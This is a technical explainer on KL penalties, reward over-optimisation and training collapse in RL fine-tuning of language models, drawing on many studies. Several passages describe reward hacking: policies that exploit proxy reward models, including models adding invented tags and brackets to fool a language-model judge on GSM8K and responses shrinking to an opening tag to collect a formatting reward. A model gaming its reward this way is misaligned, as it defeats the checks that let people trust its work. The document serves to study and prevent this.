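| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 2.07 | −0.86 | 2.2 |

Relaxing the penalty slightly raises the true reward, because most of the probability that leaves A goes to B. The true reward is highest near η = 1.9. Below that, the probability of C grows fast enough to outweigh the gain from B. As η approaches zero, all the probability moves to C, the true reward falls to −2, and the KL divergence rises to log 100, or 4.6 nats.

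The penalised reward does not show this. At η = 0.5, it triples from 0.32 to about 0.96 (2.07 − 0.5 × 2.2).

A real run may stop well short of the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues tested this with a known reward, a classifier's score for positive sentiment. They estimated the optimal policy's reward by sampling many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by the exponential factor. After two million training samples, PPO's reward was still clearly below the optimum at the same KL divergence, and longer training closed most of the gap. How close a run gets to the optimum set by η therefore depends on the number of training steps.

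### Is the penalty the same as early stopping?

Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size with several KL penalties. With larger penalties, the KL divergence levelled off during training, and the gold score settled earlier. But the runs all followed the same curve of gold score against KL divergence. The penalty determined how far along the curve a run went but did not raise the curve's peak. In this respect it acted like early stopping, because an unpenalised run stopped at the same divergence would have had about the same gold score.

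At a given KL divergence, the penalised runs had higher proxy scores than the unpenalised runs, so the gap between proxy and gold scores was wider. Gao and colleagues set η to zero in their other experiments for this reason.

The two methods therefore lead to different policies with equal gold scores. The closed form suggests why their proxy scores differ. Among all policies with the same KL divergence, π* has the highest proxy reward, since any policy that beat it would also have a higher J. An unpenalised run stopped partway need not be at that maximum. A penalised run also takes many more steps to reach a given divergence, and during those extra steps it may find more responses that the proxy overrates.

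In the three-response example, two policies at the same distance from the reference model can have very different true rewards. At η = 1, the optimum is at 0.30 nats, with a proxy reward of 0.82 and a true reward of 0.23. A policy that moved probability only from A to B, and left C at 0.01, could reach the same 0.30 nats with a proxy reward of 0.69 and a true reward of 0.64.

In the sweep, the extra proxy reward brought no extra gold reward, but this might change with a better proxy. If the proxy were nearly as good as the gold model, higher proxy reward at the same distance should also bring higher gold reward, and the penalty would then beat early stopping. Gao and colleagues used only one size of proxy in the sweep, so they did not test this. They also warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm. They could not explain why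 PPO's own restraint on each update, which also slows the growth of KL divergence, seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

Brown and colleagues give another reason not to judge policies by the penalised objective alone. They trained one-billion-parameter models with PPO and a new algorithm that builds the closed-form relation between rewards and probabilities into its training loss. The two scored about the same on the penalised objective, but a language model acting as judge preferred the new algorithm's responses.

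### When reward errors are heavy-tailed

A KL penalty discourages a policy from making rare responses common. Kwa and colleagues prove that this protection can fail completely when the proxy reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than exp(−ct) for every c > 0.

Suppose that the reference model's responses get a proxy score above t with probability 1/t³. A score above 1,000 is then a one-in-a-billion event. A policy that produces such responses 1% of the time gains at least 10 points of average proxy reward, at a KL divergence of only about

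0.01 × log(0.01 / 10⁻⁹) ≈ 0.16 nats

Responses that score above a million are rarer still, but the policy has to produce only one per 100,000 responses for the same gain, and the divergence drops to about 0.0003 nats. A policy can make the penalty negligible at any value of η by favouring even rarer responses with higher scores. In the closed form, Z becomes infinite, so no optimal policy exists. With a light tail, where the probability of a score above t is exp(−t), the same gain would require a divergence of about 10 nats at either threshold.

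To show that true quality can stay flat while the proxy reward rises sharply, the proof also assumes that the true reward is light-tailed, so a tiny KL divergence can change its average only slightly. The errors don't have to be independent of quality. The proof further assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text, as in ordinary training with a reward model.

This shows that such policies exist, but not that PPO would find them. PPO reinforces responses that the policy has sampled, and a run of a million responses would probably never include one whose initial probability is one in a billion. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would grow together. Capping the reward rules out this particular failure but can introduce other errors. For example, capped rewards would give a trading system no incentive to avoid very large losses.

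The finding that two open reward models look mostly light-tailed is based on 30,000 strings of random tokens scored with each model, and 16,000 passages written by a chat model and scored with the larger one. The larger model's scores looked roughly normal on the chat model's text but were ambiguous on random strings. Even the directed search for overrated text covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible token sequences, so it can't exclude rare extreme errors.

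Even if the proxy reward's errors are light-tailed, the KL penalty may not prevent over-optimisation when those errors depend on the quality of the response. Kwa and colleagues show that this can happen even when the proxy is right on average at every level of quality. If the proxy is noisy only for middling responses, those responses will get the most extreme scores, and selecting for those scores stops improving quality.

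### Fixed and adaptive coefficients

Ziegler and colleagues used a fixed η for summarisation, 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. In their experiments on writing style they chose a KL divergence instead and let a controller adjust η after each batch:

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2

η_next = η (1 + 0.1e)

With the 10-nat target used for positive sentiment, a divergence of 11 nats raises the KL coefficient η by 1% per batch. At 12 nats or more, η rises by the maximum of 2% per batch, so it takes about 35 batches to double. If the divergence is below the target, η shrinks in the same way. Adjusting η this way made runs with different random seeds easier to compare.

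With an adaptive coefficient, the developer still has to choose a good KL divergence instead of a good η. A constant divergence also doesn't guarantee constant quality. In the three-response example, a policy could start 0.30 nats from the reference model with a true reward of 0.64, then climb to the highest proxy reward at that distance, and its true reward would fall to 0.23. Kwa and colleagues make a related argument that, when errors are heavy-tailed, a policy under a fixed KL limit can give up ordinary quality to reach more extreme exploits.

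Adaptive control is now little used. Lambert notes that Hugging Face removed the controller when it rewrote its training library, and that practitioners now favour a small fixed η or no penalty.

### Decreasing the coefficient or resetting the reference model

A fixed reference model can hinder a long run, because the penalty also discourages real improvements. Developers can lower η in stages, or keep η unchanged and periodically replace the reference model with the current policy, which resets the measured divergence to zero.

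In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) used resets to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model over eight successive runs, with a variant of GRPO and η = 0.0001. They found that the KL term could come to dominate the loss, making policy updates smaller and smaller. When they extended the first run, its score on held-out programming problems dropped sharply. They reset the reference model and the optimiser's internal state, then continued with the same settings, and the validation scores improved again. Since they reset both at once, the experiment doesn't show which reset helped.

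In theory, resetting the reference model and lowering η should lead to the same place. If each stage reaches its optimum, the first stage multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(r/η), the second multiplies the result by exp(r/η) again, and after k stages

π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(k r(y)/η)

This is the optimum for the original reference model with a coefficient of η/k. In the three-response example, four stages at η = 2 would end at the policy for η = 0.5, with a true reward of −0.86. On this reasoning, resets only postpone over-optimisation.

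Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues tested this equivalence in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). They used a variant of GRPO to train models to summarise Reddit posts, and an eight-billion-parameter gold model to label the preference data and judge the results. Most reset runs changed the reference model every 200 steps. With the best fixed η they found, the gold model preferred the policy's summaries to the reference summaries 62.2% of the time for a one-billion-parameter model and 54.1% for a half-billion-parameter model. Resets raised these rates to 78.1% and 70.2%, but made almost no difference for a 1.5-billion-parameter model (82.5% without resets, 82.0% with them).

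They then compared resets to a decreasing schedule for η, using the one-billion-parameter model. The schedule kept the original reference model and divided η by the current stage number, so in theory each stage had the same optimum as the corresponding stage with resets. The schedule clearly beat a constant η but did not match the resets. They also compared resets at η = 0.3 to a constant η of 0.06. The proxy rewards were similar after 1,200 steps, but the gold reward was much higher with resets.

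Ackermann and colleagues suggest that a reset keeps the policy near the region it has just reached, where the proxy was still accurate. A lower η only weakens the pull towards the original reference model. Their results also limit what one can conclude from Gao and colleagues' sweep. With resets, the gold score was higher at a given KL divergence than with any fixed η they tried, so the gold score can depend on how the policy reached that divergence as well as on the divergence itself.

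Resets helped less consistently on a broader set of instructions. Ackermann and colleagues ran the whole process three times on this set with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, including new reward models. Resets beat the ordinary KL penalty in one repetition and lost in the other two. Resets are also slow, because longer stages worked better and each stage needs many steps after the reward has levelled off.

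### Penalising the gradient instead

The same paper offers an explanation for why resets help, and a method based on it. After each reset, the gradient norm (the size of the update computed from the reward) jumped, then declined once the reward had levelled off. The proxy's error on the policy's own responses declined with it, as did the sharpness of the solution (how much proxy reward the policy loses when its weights change slightly).

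Ackermann and colleagues argue that sharp peaks in the proxy reward are often errors. If two responses are nearly alike, their true rewards should be close, so a proxy that scores them very differently must be wrong about at least one. Suppose that the true rewards of such a pair differ by at most 0.5, while the proxy scores differ by more than 3. Their bound then says that the proxy's expected loss on preference labels exceeds the best possible loss by at least

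2(σ(3) − σ(0.5))² × P ≈ 0.22P

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in reward into the probability of a preference, and P is the probability that the policy produces such a pair. A policy that avoids sharp peaks keeps this part of the proxy's error small. Their full proof, which links small gradients to fewer such pairs, assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise. Text is made of discrete tokens, so for language models the argument is a motivation and the evidence is experimental.

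Gradient regularisation subtracts a penalty proportional to the squared gradient norm from the reward objective. For each batch, the program computes the gradient, shifts the weights slightly along it, and computes the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients gives a direction towards flatter regions. The method needs no reference model, but it requires an extra pass through the policy.

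On the broader instruction set, the regularised three-billion-parameter model won 59.2% of comparisons with reference answers, against 52.8% with a KL penalty, 49.2% with resets and 44.2% with no regularisation. GPT-4.1 Nano both labelled the preference data and judged the results, so this comparison can't reveal errors that the judge makes consistently. The method could also steer a policy towards a broad region where the proxy is wrong, as Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge, and the gradient norm would then look healthy throughout.

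### Why many reasoning runs drop the penalty

Reasoning models often learn from tasks with answers that a program can check. According to Lambert, rewards based on these checks are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models, so there is less to gain from keeping the policy near its starting point. Ackermann and colleagues' experiments on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, show how much this gain depends on the reward. They trained the same models either with a rule that checked the answer or with a small language model that graded it, and in both cases also rewarded correct formatting. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

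| Model size and reward | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, rule | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| 1.5B, rule | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| 0.5B, language-model judge | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| 1.5B, language-model judge | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

With the rule, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy and made little difference to the larger one's. With the judge, the larger model learned almost nothing useful without a penalty and lost its initial ability. Models trained without the penalty could get high grades by adding unnecessary brackets and invented tags that caused the judge to make grading errors. Ackermann and colleagues did not tune the penalty for these tasks, so a smaller η might have lowered accuracy less with the rule.

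Another reason to drop the KL penalty is speed. A model learning to write long chains of reasoning may need to move far from its starting point, and the penalty slows that movement. Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5, a 2026 model, removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement". Dropping it also removes the need to run a reference model. Sources disagree about Kimi K2. Ackermann and colleagues list it among the models trained with a KL penalty, whereas Lambert describes the recipes from K2 to K3 as having neither a penalty nor a reference policy.

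Another kind of drift has become more pressing for models that use tools over many turns. The program that generates responses and the program that trains the policy can assign different probabilities to the same tokens, because they use different software or the weights have changed since the response was generated. In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained models to carry out tasks in a computer terminal and excluded tokens from the update when these two probabilities differed too much. Lambert, who worked on the project, reports that a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe set the KL coefficient η to zero.

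Other developers found they needed the KL penalty. Liu and colleagues argue that the case for removing it applies mainly to models with no earlier fine-tuning, while theirs could already write coherent reasoning. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that removing the penalty easily led to collapse and that a coefficient of 0.0001 prevented it, though this may be specific to spatial problems.

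At η = 0.0001, a drift of 100 nats reduces the reward by only 0.01 points, so the penalty hardly limits how far a policy will drift to get a correct answer worth 1 point. The closed form shows that the penalty can still affect how the policy divides probability among correct answers. Suppose the reference model gives two different correct answers with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1, and is wrong the rest of the time. If η is exactly zero, every policy that is always correct is optimal, including one that only ever gives the first answer. With any tiny positive η, the best policy gives the first answer about two-thirds of the time and the second about one-third, which matches their ratio in the reference model.

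This fits what Liu and colleagues observed. Without a penalty, their model's outputs lost variety early in training. Both a coefficient of 0.0001 and a higher upper clipping limit slowed this decline. The higher limit lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. Liu and colleagues used both methods together, but developers who set η to zero can still preserve variety in other ways.

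## Why do PPO runs suddenly lose reward or crash?

Over-optimisation alone cannot explain a fall in the proxy reward, because an over-optimised policy is still getting better at earning it. Small drops can be harmless, for instance when a batch contains harder prompts. But if the penalised reward falls a long way and stays down while the KL coefficient η is constant, the updates are worsening the objective they are meant to improve.

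A simple model shows how this can happen. Let g be the true gradient of the penalised reward, h the step size, and c the rate at which the objective curves downwards in every direction. The program knows only an estimate of g, with a random error whose mean squared length is v. The expected change in the objective from one step is

h‖g‖² − (ch²/2)(‖g‖² + v)

With c = 1, h = 0.1, v = 9 and ‖g‖² = 1, each step gains 0.05 on average. If ‖g‖² shrinks to 0.1 as the policy nears its best and nothing else changes, each step loses about 0.036 on average. Updates therefore do harm when the estimate is too noisy or the step is too large. Errors that always point in the same direction are worse, because they do not average out.

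In this model, noise alone lowers the reward only gradually, because the gradient grows again as the policy moves away from the peak. An abrupt collapse suggests a feedback loop in which a worse policy also makes the next estimates worse.

### Critic error

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) describe their attempts to tune PPO. They trained OpenLLaMA-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, to be helpful and harmless. Before PPO, they fine-tuned it for one epoch on the preferred responses in their comparison data, which they expected to make training steadier. Many runs still failed. The model would suddenly refuse to answer or stop mid-sentence, and the average response became shorter as the reward dropped.

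Lin and colleagues searched over the learning rate, the batch size, the number of passes over each batch and η. A learning rate of 10⁻⁶, two passes and batches of 512 worked best, while batches of 128 and 2,048 were both unstable. Lowering η from 0.3 to 0.05 raised the final reward, as the closed-form optimum predicts. Below 0.05, the theoretical optimum continues to improve, but the model collapsed before reaching it and ended up worse than at 0.05. They saw this pattern across more than 20 independent runs. The threshold of 0.05 applies only to their reward scale and settings.

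In the training logs, the critic's loss rose sharply before or at the same time as the collapse. The critic is trained on the policy's responses, so when the policy changes quickly, the critic must score text unlike its training data. Its errors then distort the advantages, which moves the policy further. This would explain why a weak penalty is dangerous, but the timing doesn't prove it, because the critic's loss would also rise if the policy started writing broken sentences for another reason. Lin and colleagues tried higher, lower and changing learning rates for the critic, but none helped much.

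Lin and colleagues then saved the model at every iteration and, after a collapse, restarted from the version saved three iterations before the failure. They initialised a new critic and trained it alone for one iteration before updating the policy again. The restarted runs reached a much higher reward but easily collapsed again after another 10 to 20 iterations. They did not report restarts that kept the old critic, so the gain may have come from the new critic or simply from trying again from a good checkpoint. The second collapse suggests that restarting removed the accumulated damage but not its cause.

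Long responses make the critic's errors more important. In PPO's advantage estimate, a prediction error k tokens ahead has weight λᵏ when γ is 1. With λ = 0.95, the final reward still has a weight of about 7% at the first token of a 53-token summary. At a distance of 1,000 tokens the weight is about 5 × 10⁻²³, so the early tokens of a long chain of reasoning learn from the critic's predictions and practically nothing else. With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and leave

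Âₜ = (total reward from token t onwards) − V(sₜ)

A wrong V(sₜ) then adds noise but no systematic error, because it depends only on the text before the token.

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) attributes PPO's failures on long reasoning to this decay of the reward signal and to a badly initialised critic. Developers often initialise the critic from the reward model, which learned to score finished responses, but the critic has to judge unfinished ones. The paper proposes training the critic before the policy starts to change, and using separate values of λ for the critic and the policy. *SPPO*, by Wang, Li and colleagues, also attributes PPO's failures to the difficulty of assigning credit over long reasoning, and applies PPO to whole responses instead of single tokens.

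GRPO has no critic and collapses too, so critic error can't be the only cause.

### Extreme probability ratios

PPO's clipping sets no limit on the ratio of a bad token whose probability has risen. Suppose such a token has an advantage of −1 and its probability has risen tenfold. With ε = 0.2, the objective is min(−10, −1.2) = −10, which is the unclipped term. The update then pushes the probability back down, as it should, but with a strength proportional to the ratio:

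gradient of ρₜÂₜ = ρₜÂₜ × gradient of log π(aₜ|sₜ)

This token has ten times the weight of a token whose probability hasn't changed. Rare tokens reach high ratios easily, since a rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 already gives a ratio of 100. A token's probability can rise even if the policy isn't rewarded for it, because updates for other tokens change the same parameters. A few bad tokens can then dominate the batch's gradient.

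Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) tested whether this causes collapse in *CPGD*. They trained a vision-language model, QwenVL2.5-7B, on questions with checkable answers, without a KL penalty towards a reference model. They compared ten variants that used the same hyperparameters but computed the update differently. Some used the probability ratio in the loss, as PPO does, and others used the plain policy gradient, which weights the log-probability by the advantage.

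| Training loss | Result |
|---|---|
| GRPO, RLOO and REINFORCE++ (all with PPO's clipping) | Collapsed midway |
| GRPO without clipping | Collapsed midway |
| GRPO with the ratio capped at 3 for negative advantages | Stable |
| GRPO with a penalty on distance from the previous policy | Stable |
| Policy gradient with clipping, with or without that penalty | Stable |
| Policy gradient without clipping, with or without that penalty | No ratio instability, but responses shrank to almost nothing |

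RLOO and REINFORCE++ are similar to GRPO but calculate the advantage differently. The two stable versions of GRPO are the best evidence that large ratios mattered, because each adds one restraint on the ratio to a method that otherwise collapsed. The comparison doesn't show what made the ratios large. A cap can also leave a bad token's probability too high, because the token no longer affects the update once its ratio exceeds the cap.

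The last row shows a different failure, in which the policy gradient without clipping led to responses that contained little more than an opening tag. These responses earned the reward for correct formatting without any reasoning. Because training exploited part of the reward, this is closer to over-optimisation than to collapse. Clipping prevented this failure, although it affected only about 1% of ratios.

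### When sampling and training software disagree

The software that generates responses is built for speed and differs from the software that computes updates. Both load the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders, so rounding after each addition can give different results. The responses therefore come from a slightly different distribution than the one used to compute the updates, which is called training-inference mismatch.

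*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B in which the sampling software continued the words "The problem states" with "that". Given the same text and weights, the training software assigned the highest probability, about 56%, to a colon and a line break. Such disagreements are rare. In a run with a smaller model, the average difference in log-probability was small, but the largest difference in a batch was sometimes close to 1, a factor of 2.7 in probability.

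To isolate the effect, the same study built VeXact, a sampling program that reproduces the training program's probabilities exactly. It first compared VeXact with vLLM, a widely used sampling program, by training Qwen3-30B-A3B with each. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network. Both runs used REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method that makes one update per batch and has no probability ratio. With vLLM, the training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, and the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the reward rose to 0.753 and the AIME score to 0.534. Mismatch was the only difference between the two runs, so it can cause a collapse by itself. Because REINFORCE has no ratios, the ratios that Liu, Meng and colleagues identified are not necessary for a collapse.

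A similar contrast appeared with GRPO and a 1.7-billion-parameter model. VeXact held the training reward at around 0.93. With vLLM, the outcome depended on where the program got π_old, the old probability in the ratio's denominator:

- When the training software recalculated π_old, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 in the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and collapsed to nearly zero after about step 1,665.
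- When the program used the probabilities that vLLM had recorded, the reward fell to about 0.4 and did not reach zero.

Recalculating the probabilities gives PPO's ratio a denominator that doesn't come from the distribution that produced the responses. The resulting error was larger for tokens with negative advantages, so it biased the updates. Using the recorded probabilities corrects the denominator, but the gradient still comes from the training software, and an improvement there may not carry over to the software that generates the responses. In the first ten steps of a small test, 17.3% of the changes in token log-probability went in the wrong direction for the token's advantage, compared with none under VeXact. VeXact's benefit held up with two more random seeds, another dataset and a Llama model, though all the main experiments concern mathematics.

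Clipping doesn't solve the problem, because it limits how far the policy moves during an update and the mismatch exists before the update begins. The same rounding effects can also make identical runs produce different results, because some GPU operations add numbers in an order that varies between executions. This may be why the Gemma run described earlier collapsed once and then succeeded with the same seeds.

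### Why exact correction is unstable

In principle, developers can correct for mismatch by weighting each token by p/q, where p is its probability in the training software and q its probability in the sampling software. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show why this can backfire. They write the weight as

p/q = p + (1 − p)D, where D = [p/(1 − p)] / [q/(1 − q)]

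D is the ratio of the odds that the two programs give the token. If D = 3, a token with p = 0.5 gets a weight of 2, while a token with p = 0.99 gets 1.02. The same disagreement changes the weight far more for uncertain tokens.

In a trained mixture-of-experts model, the average of D was about 7, but the average of D² was 9.2 million because a few tokens had enormous values. The random error of an update depends on squared weights, so even after the factor 1 − p had reduced these values, the bound on the error was more than twenty times as large with exact correction as with none. Mixture-of-experts models are especially vulnerable because a tiny rounding difference can send a token to different experts, and the difference then spreads through the later layers. In a dense model, D stayed close to 1.

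Practical corrections therefore accept some systematic error in return for less noise. Yu and colleagues capped D at a constant and obtained the best average over five mathematics benchmarks on all three mixture-of-experts models they tested. In the VeXact study, both capping the token weights and discarding responses with too much accumulated mismatch gave results close to those without mismatch. But the thresholds are hard to set without an exact reference like VeXact, which is slower.

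*Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch arises partly from the optimisation itself. It links the mismatch to noisy gradients, and reports that lowering the learning rate when responses suddenly lengthen stabilises training and reduces the mismatch. A purely numerical defect shouldn't respond to the learning rate. The two accounts are compatible if rounding causes the initial error and large updates then move the policy towards text on which the programs disagree more, in which case removing either the rounding error or the large updates would break the loop.

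### Stale and altered samples

Samples can also come from the wrong distribution because they are old, because the sampling model uses coarser numbers, or because the developers changed how it picks tokens. Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy*, measure the problem with the effective sample size of the ratios in a batch:

ESS = (mean of ρ)² / (mean of ρ²)

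The normalised effective sample size equals 1 when all tokens have the same probability ratio. If 999 tokens have a ratio of 1 and one has a ratio of 100, it is 0.11, so the batch of 1,000 is equivalent to about 110 equally weighted tokens. P3O uses this measure in place of a fixed clipping range. As it falls, P3O gives the tokens less weight and pulls the policy harder towards the one that generated the samples.

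In one experiment, Qwen3-8B-Base generated responses in an 8-bit number format but was trained in a 16-bit one. GRPO and P3O both peaked at step 16, with rewards of 0.542 and 0.550. By step 22 GRPO's reward was lower than at the start of training, and by step 27 it was under 0.1. P3O's reward was still above 0.49 at step 35. GRPO also got worse on new problems, with its accuracy on AIME 2024 falling from 15.4% at step 15 to 0.2% at step 30. Accuracy before any training was 7.7%.

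In another experiment, a four-billion-parameter model sampled at a temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely tokens more common. GRPO's reward dropped from 0.567 at step 21 to 0.199 at step 23, while P3O's did not collapse. But the recorded probabilities left out the effect of temperature, so the effective sample size couldn't reflect the change in sampling. P3O's success therefore remains unexplained. At a temperature of 0.6, both methods collapsed.

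Fakoor and colleagues also tried a variant of P3O that pulls the policy towards two earlier policies, the one that generated the samples and the one at the start of the iteration. At a temperature of 1.2, it peaked at 0.673 within the first 16 steps, then fell to 0.012 by step 24, where the run ended. They did not find the cause. The variant is the same as P3O when there is only one update per iteration, and they did not record how many updates these runs used. They also ran each configuration only once, so chance may account for some of the difference.

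A run can recover after a sharp drop. When the program trained on responses up to ten policy versions old, GRPO fell from 0.665 at step 3 to 0.237 at step 6, then recovered to finish at 0.510. Tighter clipping is not reliably safer. In runs with fresh samples and one update per iteration, GRPO finished at 0.196 with ε = 0.2 and at 0.514 with ε = 0.6. The ratios in these runs differed from 1 only because of mismatch, so clipping could not have been limiting the policy's own movement.

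### Reduced numerical precision

Coarse number formats make these disagreements larger. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 represents numbers between 4 and 8 in steps of about 0.031. Rounding two log-probabilities near −5 to this format can therefore change the ratio of the probabilities by up to 3%, not counting errors that build up inside the network. FP16, another 16-bit format, has steps of about 0.004 in the same range.

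*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) recommends switching to FP16 for this reason. FP16 trades range for finer steps, so it can't represent numbers above 65,504, and very small gradients become zero. The usual remedy is to multiply the loss by a large factor before computing the gradients, then divide the gradients by the same factor before the update. The software raises the factor while the gradients stay finite and lowers it as soon as one becomes infinite. Most training libraries already include this, so the switch takes only a few lines of code.

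### Normalisation that keeps updates large

Many programs rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard deviation of 1, which protects the policy from reward models whose scores vary widely. Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, first normalised the reward scores with a moving average, but their runs often diverged suddenly. Training stayed stable for a long time when they normalised the advantages in each batch instead.

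It also prevents the advantages from shrinking when the differences in reward do. Four responses with rewards of 5.00, 5.00, 5.01 and 5.01 get the same advantages as four with rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1, even if the difference of 0.01 is only noise in the reward model. Kutalev and Markoff observed that when the reward stopped growing, the gradient stayed about as large as before but its direction became chaotic, and the model slowly deteriorated. In the simple model above, this corresponds to a shrinking g with an unchanged v. Kutalev and Markoff recommend lowering the learning rate or stopping at that point. They did not test the explanation separately, and some of the late decline may have been over-optimisation.

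Haque and colleagues describe a collapse with the opposite cause, unbounded rewards. A few extreme rewards produced advantages large enough to push small models towards text to which the reference model assigns very low probability, and the output became incoherent. They normalised the rewards, limited them to three standard deviations from the mean, and skipped any small batch whose average ratio exceeded 5. Limiting the rewards stops single responses from dominating, but it doesn't restore the brake that normalisation removes.

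### How runs crash

A run can crash because of an invalid number. PPO computes its ratio as the exponential of a difference in log-probabilities. The result overflows to infinity when the difference exceeds about 89 in 32-bit arithmetic, or about 11 in FP16. Subtracting infinity from infinity, or multiplying infinity by zero, gives "not a number" (NaN). One NaN in the gradient can spread to every weight in a single update, leaving the model with no valid probabilities to sample from. GRPO can also produce NaN because it divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, and both are zero when all the responses to a prompt earn the same reward. Programs avoid this by adding a small constant to the denominator.

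In Haque and colleagues' tests on a 70-million-parameter model, faulty set-ups failed in different ways. In one version, the training library had frozen the only weights that PPO was supposed to change, without warning, and the reward did not change. When they unfroze the weights but used no reference model, the run failed in its first small batch. A third version with all their safeguards completed 250 steps, but it differed from the second in several ways, so the tests don't show which safeguard was essential.

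The other common cause is running out of memory. Kutalev and Markoff fitted PPO's four networks onto their GPUs by loading one base model and representing the other three as small sets of added weights. The remaining memory has to hold intermediate results, which grow with the length of the responses. If the program stores the scores for every possible next token at all positions at once, a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens takes about 0.6 gigabytes for a 1,000-token response in 32-bit numbers, and about 4.9 gigabytes for an 8,192-token response. A program that has enough memory at step 100 can therefore run out at step 1,000 because the policy has learned to write longer responses.

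A length limit caps this growth, but responses may still lengthen until they reach it. In Fakoor and colleagues' evaluations, every response from one model trained with GRPO reached the limit, whether it was 4,096 or 16,384 tokens. Developers who test memory use with the starting model's short responses will underestimate how much memory the run needs.

### Why surviving runs are not a random sample

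Researchers who report only completed runs give a distorted picture, because whether a run survives depends on its settings and on how the policy changes. Out-of-memory crashes remove the runs with the longest responses, while collapses remove runs with a weak penalty, a high learning rate or an unlucky seed.

Excluding collapsed runs can reverse a comparison. Suppose ten runs at η = 0.05 all finish with a reward of 5. Of ten runs at η = 0.03, three finish with a reward of 6 and seven collapse to 1. If we average only the surviving runs, 0.03 looks better, by 6 to 5, but its average over all ten runs is 2.5.

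Lin and colleagues' published results went through two such filters. Their comparison of KL penalties starts at η = 0.05 because runs with lower values collapsed, so it covers only the range in which PPO worked. They also ran three seeds with the final settings and kept the best models. If final rewards are normally distributed across seeds, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. If each run had an even chance of collapsing, at least one of the three would still survive 87.5% of the time, so a reader who saw only the best model could not tell that the method ever collapses.

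Fixing the crashes doesn't guarantee good results. All fifteen of Haque and colleagues' main runs finished, but only three improved the reward by a statistically significant amount, and one made it significantly worse. If the weaker runs had crashed, the remaining ones would have made PPO look more effective than it was.

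## Which signals warn that a run is over-optimising or about to collapse?

A developer needs signals other than the proxy reward to stop a failing run in time. Some, such as KL divergence and response length, are available from the training run itself. Others require an extra model or a separate evaluation.

### Divergence, perplexity and length

Zheng and colleagues looked for warning signs in 2023 by comparing good runs with bad ones. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Chinese model with plain PPO on 20,000 prompts about helpfulness and 8,000 about harmlessness, sampling 128 responses at a time. As the rising proxy reward diverged from the policy's win rate against its starting model, three other measurements changed markedly. The KL divergence rose, the responses became uniformly longer, and their perplexity fell.

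Perplexity measures how uncertain the policy is about its own text. For a response of T tokens it is

PPL = exp( −(1/T) Σ log π(aₜ|sₜ) )

A perplexity of 4 means the policy is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Perplexity falls when the policy starts to rely on stock phrases.

The three measurements are closely related. If PPL_ref is the reference model's perplexity on the same response, the logarithm in the KL penalty equals

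log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] = T (log PPL_ref − log PPL)

A 100-token response with a perplexity of 4 under the reference model and 3 under the policy contributes about 29 nats to the KL divergence. A response twice as long with the same perplexities contributes about 58. The divergence can therefore rise because the policy's perplexity falls, the reference model's perplexity rises, or the responses get longer. Dividing by the number of tokens removes the effect of length.

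Zheng and colleagues found that these measurements could reveal serious deviations but could not rank two models of similar quality. Early changes were also a poor guide, because length and perplexity moved in much the same way at the start of training whichever stabilising method they used, even in runs that stayed stable. They suspected that a bias in the reward model caused these early changes. A slow trend that never levelled off was more worrying. Some settings looked stable for a while as all the measurements rose slowly, and they inferred that these runs would also fail if they continued.

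A policy can improve even when its divergence stays small. When Zheng and colleagues used a KL penalty, the responses improved considerably while the divergence stayed close to zero. Their final recipe, PPO-max, combined this penalty with normalised and clipped rewards and ran stably for 10,000 steps. Human judges preferred its English model to the starting model by 62% to 5% on harmlessness prompts and by 44% to 30% on helpfulness prompts. Zheng and colleagues still warn that stability does not guarantee better results.

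### A long tail in the rewards

They also plotted the distribution of the reward model's scores on a fixed set of validation prompts. The distribution kept its shape while training was stable. It grew a long tail of very high scores after pattern collapse, when a few overrated patterns dominated the responses.

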